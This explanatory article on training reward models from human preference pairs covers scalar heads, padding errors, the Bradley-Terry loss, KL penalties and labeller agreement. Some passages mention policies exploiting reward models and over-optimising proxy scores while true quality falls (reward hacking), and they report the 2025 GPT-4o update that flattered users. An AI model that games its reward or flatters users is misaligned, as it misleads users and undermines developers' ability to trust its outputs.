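# Training reward models from human preference pairs: scalar heads, frozen base weights and over-optimisation

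## What is a reward model, and why learn one from comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to track how much people would prefer that response to others. Developers train it on human judgements, then use it in place of the people who made them. A second model, the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the policy more likely to write responses that score well. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known when OpenAI credited it in the 2022 announcement of ChatGPT. RLHF suits tasks where nobody can write a rule that separates good answers from bad ones, but most readers can tell which of two answers they prefer.

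### Language models and the training loop

A language model is a probability distribution over text. The text is cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The version of GPT-2 that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

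π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

The software writes a response by drawing a token at random from the distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. The same prompt can therefore yield many different responses, some better than others.

Pretraining fits this distribution to trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model continues text well but answers questions badly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a pretrained model that is asked for the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by continuing the next-token training on prompts paired with good responses. Developers usually compute the update from the response tokens alone, so that the model learns only to respond. This is training by imitation, and the derivation in *Reinforcement Learning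 for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) shows a limit of it, which is that every token of a demonstration carries the same weight in the update. The data contain no bad answers to avoid and don't indicate whether one acceptable answer is better than another.

RLHF starts with the fine-tuned model as its policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response. Suppose the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the developers sample two responses from the policy. One advises blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and soaking the shirt in detergent before the wash. The other says that wine stains are stubborn and recommends washing the shirt as usual. A labeller reads both and picks the first. The developers store the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one as a preference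 triple. According to Lambert, this stage used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe most later work started from.

Next, the developers fit the reward model to the triples. It usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a small layer that outputs a single number in place of the layer that predicts words. Training adjusts the parameters until preferred responses tend to score above rejected ones. In the example, the blotting answer might score 1.3 and the other 0.4. A person has already ranked that pair, so the model is useful mainly because it can now score responses no person has read.

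The last step doesn't involve the labellers. The policy writes a new response to the wine question, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable and low-scoring ones less. Most of the classic experiments use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes many small updates and limits how far each one can shift the policy's probabilities. Over thousands of prompts, the policy shifts toward answers with usable steps, provided the reward model has learned that labellers liked such steps. Some teams stop there, while others collect fresh comparisons on the improved policy's responses and repeat the process. Wang and colleagues note that PPO-based RLHF keeps four networks in memory at once: the policy, a copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much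 reward to expect.

### Why people compare instead of grading

A reward model scores responses while the policy trains because paying labellers to score every one would be too expensive. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million sampled responses, but had 5,000 human comparisons for their simplest tasks and 60,000 for summarisation.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had met the same obstacle two years earlier, outside language. Their agents played Atari games and moved simulated robots, tasks in which reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and chose the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. A reward model trained on these choices supplied the reward everywhere else, so people gave feedback on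 less than 1% of the agent's interactions. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. It seems hard to write a reward formula for a backflip, and a backflip is also hard to demonstrate for an agent to imitate, but a viewer only has to recognise a better attempt. Unlike the staged loop described above, this system trained the policy and the reward model side by side, with new comparisons arriving throughout.

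Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to pretrained language models. They trained the models to continue book excerpts in a positive or vividly descriptive style, and evaluators preferred the trained policy's text to the original model's 86% of the time. Their labellers chose the best of four responses, to get more information from each prompt they read. Choosing between two responses later became the common format.

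Ziegler and colleagues explain in a footnote why they asked labellers to compare answers rather than score each one. In early experiments, people found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, and on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. The footnote includes no figures, but the problem is familiar. Two labellers may give the same answer a seven and a five, and one labeller may grade more harshly after a run of good answers. When one person judges two answers side by side, these differences in scale largely cancel out. Christiano and colleagues make a similar but more limited observation, that comparisons were easier for people in some domains and equally useful for learning what they wanted.

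Comparisons have their own drawbacks. A choice records which response won but not by how much, so a slight preference and an overwhelming one look the same in the data. People also choose inconsistently. In the Ziegler paper, the researchers picked the best of four responses themselves and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. A reward model fitted to such data can at best estimate which answer people tend to choose.

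### Two ways to use the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 16, the policy writes sixteen answers about the wine stain and the user sees one. Every question therefore requires sixteen times as much generation, for as long as the system is in use. Reinforcement learning does its extra computation once, during training, and afterwards the policy needs to generate only one response per question.

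Both methods shift the distribution of responses away from where it started, and KL divergence measures how far. To calculate it, we draw responses from the new distribution, divide each response's new probability by its original probability, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a response that has become about 2.7 times as probable contributes one nat to the average.

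For best-of-n the divergence has a simple form:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all the responses the policy might give by score. Let u be the fraction that score lower than a given response. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so picking the best multiplies a response's probability by that factor. The logarithm of the factor is log n + (n − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/n among the picked responses, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is exact when no two responses tie; ties make the true divergence smaller. For n = 16 it is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000 it is only about 5.9 nats, since each tenfold increase in n adds roughly 2.3 nats.

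Reinforcement learning has no such built-in brake. Given enough updates, a policy can move very far from its starting point, and so the usual practice is to charge it for the distance. The policy trains on a modified reward,

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score, π the current policy, π₀ the policy at the start and β a constant that the developers choose. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the subtracted term equals β times the KL divergence. Take the blotting answer with its score of 1.3, set β to 0.1, and suppose that training has made this exact answer 148 times as probable as it was at the start. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, the penalty is 0.5, and the policy receives 0.8. A different answer that scores only 1.0, but is no more probable than it ever was, now earns more. A larger β holds the policy closer to its origin, and a smaller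 one leaves it freer to pursue the score.

Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in what the policy writes. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. And it keeps the policy within the range of responses where the reward model's scores are valid. This last reason applies to any use of a reward model, because the score is a proxy for the true quality of a response and is based on a limited number of comparisons between responses of the kind the starting policy produced. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Experiments with reward models have shown this effect, with true quality falling while the score kept rising.

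OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The signal was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes reward agreement, and the updated model flattered them and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the release began. The company's early assessment attributed the problem to several changes made together, so the clicks were probably one cause among others.

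### Where learned reward models stand in 2026

In the InstructGPT recipe, the main source of reward was a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Training now also uses two other kinds of reward, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution, and dominate training in mathematics and programming. Rubric-based rewards are used for open-ended tasks. A language model judges the response on each criterion in a written list, and software combines the judgements into one number. The drawback of rubric-based rewards is that they depend heavily on the quality of the judge.

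Laboratories disagree about how useful this leaves scalar reward models. The Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in abandoning them. According to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, and has replaced scalar reward models for all other tasks with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about a response in words before judging it. The policy itself serves as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. The report describes the amount of human annotation still used as minimal.

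*GLM-5* (2026), from another Chinese developer, keeps a mixture of three reward sources for general conversation so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. It reports that rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Trained outcome reward models, which score a finished response, give steady signals efficiently, but policies can more easily exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models resist this better but give noisier scores.

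Developers who no longer use a scalar model often still use human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes using a generative reward model for the human-feedback stage, on the grounds that such models generalise better than traditional ones and lower the risk of exploitation. The reward model's training data still included human preferences, some from a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a generative model that compares each response with a fixed reference answer. It also describes training on preference pairs with a loss much like the one for scalar reward models. These accounts come mostly from companies that publish their models' weights. The developers of the leading closed models disclose less. For example, OpenAI mentions that its GPT-4o update used reward signals from various sources,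 covering correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, but doesn't explain how it computes or weighs them.

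## How does a language model become a network that outputs one number?

Developers turn a language model into a scalar reward model by replacing its word-predicting layer with a much smaller one, the scalar head. The rest of the network, called the backbone, starts with the language model's weights.

### From text to score

To score the answer about the wine stain, the software joins the question and answer into one sequence, adds a token that marks the end of the text, and splits the whole into tokens. It includes the question because the same answer can be good for one question and useless for another. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, then passes these vectors through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from other positions into each position's vector,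 and a further step transforms the result. The last layer's output vector at a given position is the hidden state h. Its length, the hidden size, is 2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta.

A language model multiplies h by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, with a hidden size of 1,280, that matrix holds more than 64 million numbers. A reward model computes only

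r = w · h + b

where w is a vector as long as h and b is a single number, the bias. Suppose h had just three entries, with h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), w = (0.4, −0.5, 0.2) and b = 0.1. The score would be 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the head has 2,049 parameters, while the backbone has over a billion. Some implementations leave out the bias. McCormick (2025) counts 4,096 values in the head that Hugging Face's standard library adds to a Llama 3 model, which equals the model's hidden size, so that head has no bias. A linear head can only weigh features that the backbone has already computed, so anything the score reflects about the text's meaning must already be present in h.

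The network produces a hidden state at every position, and the head conventionally takes the last one. In most language models, attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones, so only the final position draws on the whole prompt and response. The reference code in Lambert therefore takes the hidden state of the last token that isn't padding, which is normally the end-of-text token.

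Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts and, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reported what the head outputs at tokens before the end token. For one summary, their one-billion-parameter reward model gave −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 a few words later, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end token. Training had corrected only the output at the end token, so the earlier outputs don't measure the quality of a partial summary. These earlier outputs were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model the team examined. Huang and colleagues also cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the company's newer systems read the score at a special token reserved for it.

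### Padding and missing endings

Graphics processors handle many sequences at once as a rectangular block, so the software fills the shorter rows with padding tokens. If the head mistakenly reads the hidden state at a padding token, the score comes from a position that training never corrected, and it can change with the amount of padding in the row. This mistake doesn't crash the program, because the head can compute a number from any hidden state.

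A common way to find the last real token is to count the real tokens and subtract one, because positions are numbered from zero. For five real tokens in a row of eight, this gives position 4, which is correct if the padding is on the right. If the padding is on the left, the real tokens fill positions 3 to 7, so position 4 holds the second of them and the score depends on only the first two tokens of the prompt. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* corrected this error in a Hugging Face model class, where it had produced wrong outputs and a wrong training loss without any warning. Lambert's example code uses the same count, so it also works only with padding on the right.

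The mistake is easy to make in RLHF because the two stages use different padding. Huang and colleagues padded on the right to train the reward model, but a policy needs its prompts padded on the left so that it can append new tokens on the right. When positions were handled properly, the padding side made almost no difference, changing the average score of their largest reward model (6.9 billion parameters) by about 0.0005.

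A response that reaches the length limit before it ends has no end token. Huang and colleagues call its reward undefined, since the head has learned to score only at that token. Their PPO code ignores the head's output for these responses and assigns a fixed −1, which also discourages the policy from writing overlong responses. Ziegler and colleagues had used the same −1 for continuations without a full stop in the required range and for summaries without a line break. Cutting training responses short raises a similar problem, because it could remove the text that made a labeller prefer one. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation describes a trainer that drops pairs longer than a set limit, by default 1,024 tokens, instead of truncating them.

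The end token must also differ from the padding token. Many developers use one token for both, and the usual code then excludes it from supervised fine-tuning as padding. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often doesn't learn to stop.

### Larger heads and other places to read

A small multilayer head puts a layer of nonlinear units between h and the score. With 1,024 such units on Llama-3.2-1B, the head grows from 2,049 parameters to about 2.1 million, or roughly 0.2% of the backbone's size. It can represent interactions that a weighted sum can't, for instance that detail is good in a correct answer and bad in a wrong one. When the backbone trains along with the head, its own layers can learn to encode such interactions in h, so the extra layer should matter less than on a frozen backbone.

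Another option is to average over tokens. Because a linear head computes w · h + b, averaging the hidden states and scoring the result gives the same number as scoring every token and averaging the scores. Either way, the last sentence counts for less in a longer response, and most of the averaged states come from positions before the end. A head can also take a weighted average of several layers' hidden states at the last token. According to McCormick, this might help because a vector changes from representing the current word to resembling the next one as it moves up through the layers. The final layer may have lost information that is useful for judging quality. Lambert says that open-source tools still usually use a linear head on a single final state.

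Some reward models deliberately give scores throughout the response. Lambert describes verifiers for school mathematics problems, built by Cobbe and colleagues in 2021, that predict after every token whether the solution will be correct. Their head has two parameters, a gain and a bias, applied to an output of the existing word-predicting layer. Process reward models score each step of a written solution and need a label for each step. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) proposes scoring each short segment and dividing the score evenly among its tokens, so that the policy receives feedback throughout the response and not only at the end.

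### Starting weights and the scale of the scores

The backbone can start from a model that has only been pretrained, a supervised fine-tuned model, or a published instruction-tuned model. Ziegler and colleagues started from the language model as it was before any reinforcement learning. In their experiments with continuing data collection, they retrained the reward model 19 times, each time starting from that same language model with a new random head. Huang and colleagues, following OpenAI's summarisation work, started from the supervised fine-tuned model.

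The head isn't part of the pretrained model, so its weights w start out random. Huang and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the hidden size. For d = 2,048, that standard deviation is about 0.022. If the entries of the hidden state h are typically about 1 in size, the score w · h is a sum of d random terms, each with variance of about 1/(d + 1), so the initial scores have a standard deviation of about 1 whatever the hidden size.

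After training, the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged, and the data can't determine the head's bias term, b. Huang and colleagues trained 2.8-billion-parameter reward models from four random seeds. The average score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, while accuracy on held-out pairs varied by only 0.3 percentage points.

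Such shifts don't affect best-of-n, because it only ranks responses to one prompt. They can matter in PPO: if finished responses typically scored −5, a policy would get a higher reward by never finishing and receiving the fixed −1. The spread of the scores also matters, because dividing every score by s has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL coefficient β by s. A β tuned for one reward model may therefore be far too low or too high for another.

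Several methods are used to adjust the offset or scale of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the starting model. Huang and colleagues used the head's bias to give human-written reference summaries an average score of 0, but in one of their examples a finished summary from the supervised model still scored −3.4, well below the penalty for not finishing. Hugging Face offers an extra loss term, the square of the sum of the two scores in a pair, which pulls scores toward zero during training. The recommended weight is 0.01. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes normalising and clipping rewards during policy training, using their running mean and variance.

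### Why the policy has its own network

The policy and the reward model often start as copies of the same language model. Sharing one backbone, with one head that predicts words and another that outputs a scalar, would save memory and computation. Ziegler and colleagues tried this, hoping that reinforcement learning would also improve the shared features and so keep the reward model strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it.

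"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports several failed attempts to share one network between the policy and the reward model. It attributes the failure to the imbalance between the policy's two million sampled responses and the reward model's comparisons, of which there were at most 60,000. Policy updates changed the layers beneath the scalar head, so keeping the head accurate would have taken many passes through the same comparisons, and the reward model would have overfitted them. The paper gives no measurements of the failed runs, so it is hard to know whether better tuning would have made sharing work. Sharing also means that every policy update changes the function that scores the policy. With separate networks, developers can hold the finished reward model fixed while the policy trains.

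Later designs with two heads used the word-predicting head differently. Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers to predict the next token as well as correctness, though Lambert notes that this didn't become standard. Yang and colleagues' 2024 Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs) keep the language head and add a training term that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text. In both cases the language task supplements reward modelling, so training on two million policy episodes doesn't interfere with what the same weights learn from the labels. DeepSeek-V4's policy both writes and judges responses, but it gives its judgements in words.

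The PPO implementations by Huang and colleagues and in *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training framework, also use a copy of the reward model's weights to initialise the value model. The value model then learns to predict the final reward from each partial response, while the reward model stays unchanged.

### Values inherited from the backbone

Because the head only weighs existing features, two reward models trained on the same preferences can differ if their backbones differ. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. They wrote 54 prompts asking for the best or worst thing ever in one word, and had each reward model score words from a psychological dictionary as answers. The dictionary sorts words into agency,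 which covers individual goals (success, freedom), and communion, which covers relationships (love, friendship).

When scoring answers about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The standardised differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43. The researchers also searched the whole vocabulary for the ten highest-scoring answers. On average, these included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, "Love" scored highest for one reward model and "Freedom" for another, although a single developer had trained both on the same data.

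Christian and colleagues found the same split in the original language models, both pretrained and instruction-tuned, when they compared the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assign to these words. They then paired instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of many sizes. In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" was more characteristic of the Llama model and "Love" of the Gemma model, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

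To test whether preference data would remove the difference, they trained their own reward models on the two small instruction-tuned backbones with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then persisted. Runs on a second dataset, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, suggested that reducing the gap substantially takes about 100,000 pairs or more. Even with that many pairs, reward models built on a third backbone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, still differed from the others. Yang's GRMs showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but the extra training term that preserves their backbone's language ability may also preserve its biases.

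This is good evidence that the backbone affects the scores, since the controlled runs rule out the preference data as the cause. It is less certain how much the backbone affects a trained policy. The measurements mainly cover one-word answers to open questions, where nothing in the prompt favours one answer over another. Preference data may have more influence on the score of an answer about removing stains. The controlled runs also used LoRA, which trains small additions to the network and leaves the base weights fixed. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the difference between backbones.

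### A complete recipe from 2026

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that scores how well a response fits the customs of the culture in which a situation takes place. In one scenario, a farewell at a German workplace, the appropriate response is to open the gift in front of the group. The reward model uses the standard architecture, but an AI judge supplies the preferences.

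The researchers collected about 1,600 cultural norms from existing datasets and had language models write scenarios around them. After filtering, 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures remained, and 3,521 of these were used for training. Ten language models responded to each scenario, and the researchers added responses written to vary in quality. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, graded all the responses from 1 to 5. On a sample of 100 responses, the model agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The researchers then paired responses to the same scenario that had different grades, treating the higher-graded response as the preferred one. Each scenario contributed at most eight pairs, so the training set had at most 28,168 pairs.

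The backbones were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, each with a randomly initialised linear head on the hidden state of the last non-padding token. Training updated every weight, using the usual pairwise loss. It ran for two passes over the data, in batches of 32 pairs, with sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for the smaller model and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the larger.

Before using the 4B model to train policies, the researchers rescaled its output. On 2,566 validation responses, the median score was −2.08 and the middle half of the scores ran from −7.5 to 1.79. They subtracted the median and divided by 6.89, which is the width of that middle range divided by 1.349. This estimates the standard deviation and is barely affected by extreme scores. A logistic function then mapped the result to a value between 0 and 1, which put the middle half of the responses between about 0.31 and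 0.64. An extremely high score could therefore gain little more than a good one.

Policy training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which here sampled eight responses to each prompt and compared each one's reward with the group's average. GRPO also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, so shifting or stretching all the scores would have almost no effect by itself. The rescaling matters because the logistic curve flattens extreme scores and because some runs added a second reward that had to be on a comparable scale.

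On the 222 test scenarios, choosing the best of 16 responses with the 4B reward model gave an average grade of 3.92, compared with 3.60 for a random choice and 3.83 for the best general-purpose reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Training Qwen3-4B as a policy raised its grade from 3.27 to 3.69. The judge that graded these tests had also labelled the training pairs, so some of the gain may reflect that judge's biases. On CultureForest, a separate benchmark with its own grading, the same policy improved only from 56.2 to 57.6, while a policy trained against a general-purpose reward model of the same size fell to 24.0.

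## How is the score fitted to pairs of answers?

A preference triple records which of two responses a person chose. Using that choice to correct the two responses' scores requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952.

### From an assumption to a loss

In the Bradley-Terry model every item has a positive strength p, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's share of their combined strength:

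P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A network's output can be negative, so reward modelling writes each strength as e^r, where r is the score. Let r_w be the score of the preferred response and r_l the score of the rejected one. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_w) gives

P(preferred beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_w − r_l)) = σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. Developers then look for the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of the whole dataset is a product with one factor per triple. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

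L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

averaged over the triples. Some papers write it as log(1 + e^(r_l − r_w)), which Lambert shows to be the same quantity.

Suppose that partway through training the blotting answer, which the labeller chose, scores 1.2 and the other answer scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference is −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)), which here is −(1 − 0.69) = −0.31, so gradient descent increases the difference. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the difference would be −0.8, the loss 1.17 and the derivative −0.69, so gradient descent would increase the difference more strongly.

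| Difference r_w − r_l | Probability of the label | Loss | Push on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs in the wrong order therefore dominate the update, and pairs that the model already separates well contribute little. The push raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one equally. In a linear head, it moves the weights w in the direction h_w − h_l, the difference between the two hidden states, so features that are stronger in the preferred response gain weight. (With a frozen backbone and a linear head, fitting the scores is a convex problem.)

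The fitted difference between two scores estimates the log odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other. If 77 labellers in 100 would pick the first of two responses, the average loss is lowest when σ(r_w − r_l) equals 0.77, which requires a difference of log(0.77/0.23), or 1.21.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

The arbitrary zero point of the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. The loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so adding any function c(x) of the prompt to r(x, y) doesn't change how well it fits the data. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) put it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, only differences in reward are identifiable from pairwise data.

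The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a response that scores 2 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. Two very poor answers whose scores differ by 0.8 produce the same loss as two excellent answers with the same difference. The network still gives each prompt a general level of scores, but that level comes from its starting weights and from patterns learned from other prompts.

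Evidence on how far those levels can be trusted is mixed. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that their best reward model's scores on a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and that a response scoring −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected. They recommend using such a model to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, not to filter training data by a fixed threshold. By contrast, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, found that average reward rose with the ratings that three reviewers gave individual answers on a seven-point scale. Meta concluded that it could use the score to judge single answers. But the average can follow the ratings even when the model makes large errors on individual prompts, and the pairwise loss does not prevent those errors.

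Absolute labels can add information that comparisons lack, such as whether either response is safe. Meta's annotators labelled responses as safe or unsafe, and the developers added a loss term for these labels to their safety reward model. With this term, the share of unsafe responses that scored below the model's threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while pairwise accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

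More often, developers set the zero point by convention. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted all scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), did the same with labellers' demonstrations. A single shift fixes the overall average but leaves the separate constant for each prompt undetermined.

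The centring penalty that Hugging Face offers, 0.01 × (r_w + r_l)², applies to every pair. For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the sum is 1.6 and the penalty is 0.026. Its gradient on each score is 0.032, about a tenth the size of the main loss's, and it pushes both scores down equally without changing their difference. The penalty pulls the midpoint of each pair's scores towards zero, whether both answers are excellent or both are useless.

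The undetermined constants affect neither best-of-n nor the ideal result of KL-penalised training. Liu and colleagues give the policy that maximises the penalised reward as

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. A constant added to every score for the prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor and cancels.

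### One pass, and several responses at a time

Most developers train a reward model for a single epoch, or one pass over the data, though the CRISP recipe uses two. Meta's team found that longer training could lead to overfitting. Wang and colleagues saw much higher validation loss and worse benchmark results after more than one epoch.

The form of the loss helps to explain why. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so they don't show that another person might have chosen differently. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the difference between the two scores grows, so no finite difference is best. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a related warning by Azar and colleagues about overfitting when preferences look deterministic. During the first pass through the data, the network can lower its loss on new pairs only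 by learning patterns that many pairs share. On a second pass, it can also memorise individual labels, and wrong labels produce some of the largest gradients because they contradict what the network has learned.

Training can also repeat the same responses within a single epoch. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since each response could take part in K − 1 separate updates. They then kept all pairs from a prompt together as one batch element and averaged their losses. With this change, the network processes each response only once, every prompt has the same weight, and accuracy and loss on validation data improved greatly. The 36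 pairs from nine responses also hold less information than 36 independent judgements would, because the eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the rest.

The Plackett-Luce model can also model the ranking directly. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all K responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Lambert describes it as the basis of the loss for the early Starling models. For responses that score 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5, the chance that the first wins is 0.61 and the chance that the second then beats the third is 0.71, so the full ranking has a probability of 0.44. With two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

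Label smoothing limits the differences themselves. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, and replaces the loss with

L = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d), where d = r_w − r_l

With smoothing, the push on the difference d becomes 1 − ε − σ(d), which reaches zero at d = log((1 − ε)/ε), or about 2.2 when ε = 0.1. The wine pair, at 0.8, receives a push of 0.21 instead of 0.31, and a pair already at 3 receives a small push back towards 2.2. The drawback is that smoothing also narrows the gap in pairs on which almost everyone would agree.

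### Using the strength of a preference

Labellers can often indicate how much better one response is. Meta's annotators chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". *Llama 2* builds this into the loss as a margin m, larger for stronger preferences:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

With a margin of 1, the wine pair's difference of 0.8 is too small, so the loss rises from 0.37 to 0.80 and the push from 0.31 to 0.55. Meta reports that the margin improved accuracy on pairs with a clear winner. But it also split the scores into two clusters, more so when the margin was larger, and Meta warns that algorithms such as PPO can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

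Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference, instead of subtracting that strength from the score difference as a margin. Multiplying is equivalent to repeating strongly preferred pairs in the data. Suppose labellers gave a pair the top strength of 3. If the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, the ordinary loss is 0.31, the multiplied loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13, so the margin penalises the model heavily for a pair it ordered correctly. If the model scores the preferred answer 3 points lower, the multiplied loss is 9.15 and the margin loss 6.00, so multiplication concentrates training on serious mistakes.

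### How reliable are the labels?

Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On pairs of summaries from one supervised model, the labellers agreed with the researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. Random choice would give 50%. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the task and not from careless labelling. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. The InstructGPT paper reports similar figures for a much wider range of tasks, with 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

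Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate a reward model can appear. In the summarisation training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. If every pair were equally contentious, each labeller would pick the more popular answer about 83% of the time, and a perfect model would match a new label just as often. If labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect model would match only 72% of labels. The true ceiling lies between 72% and 83%.

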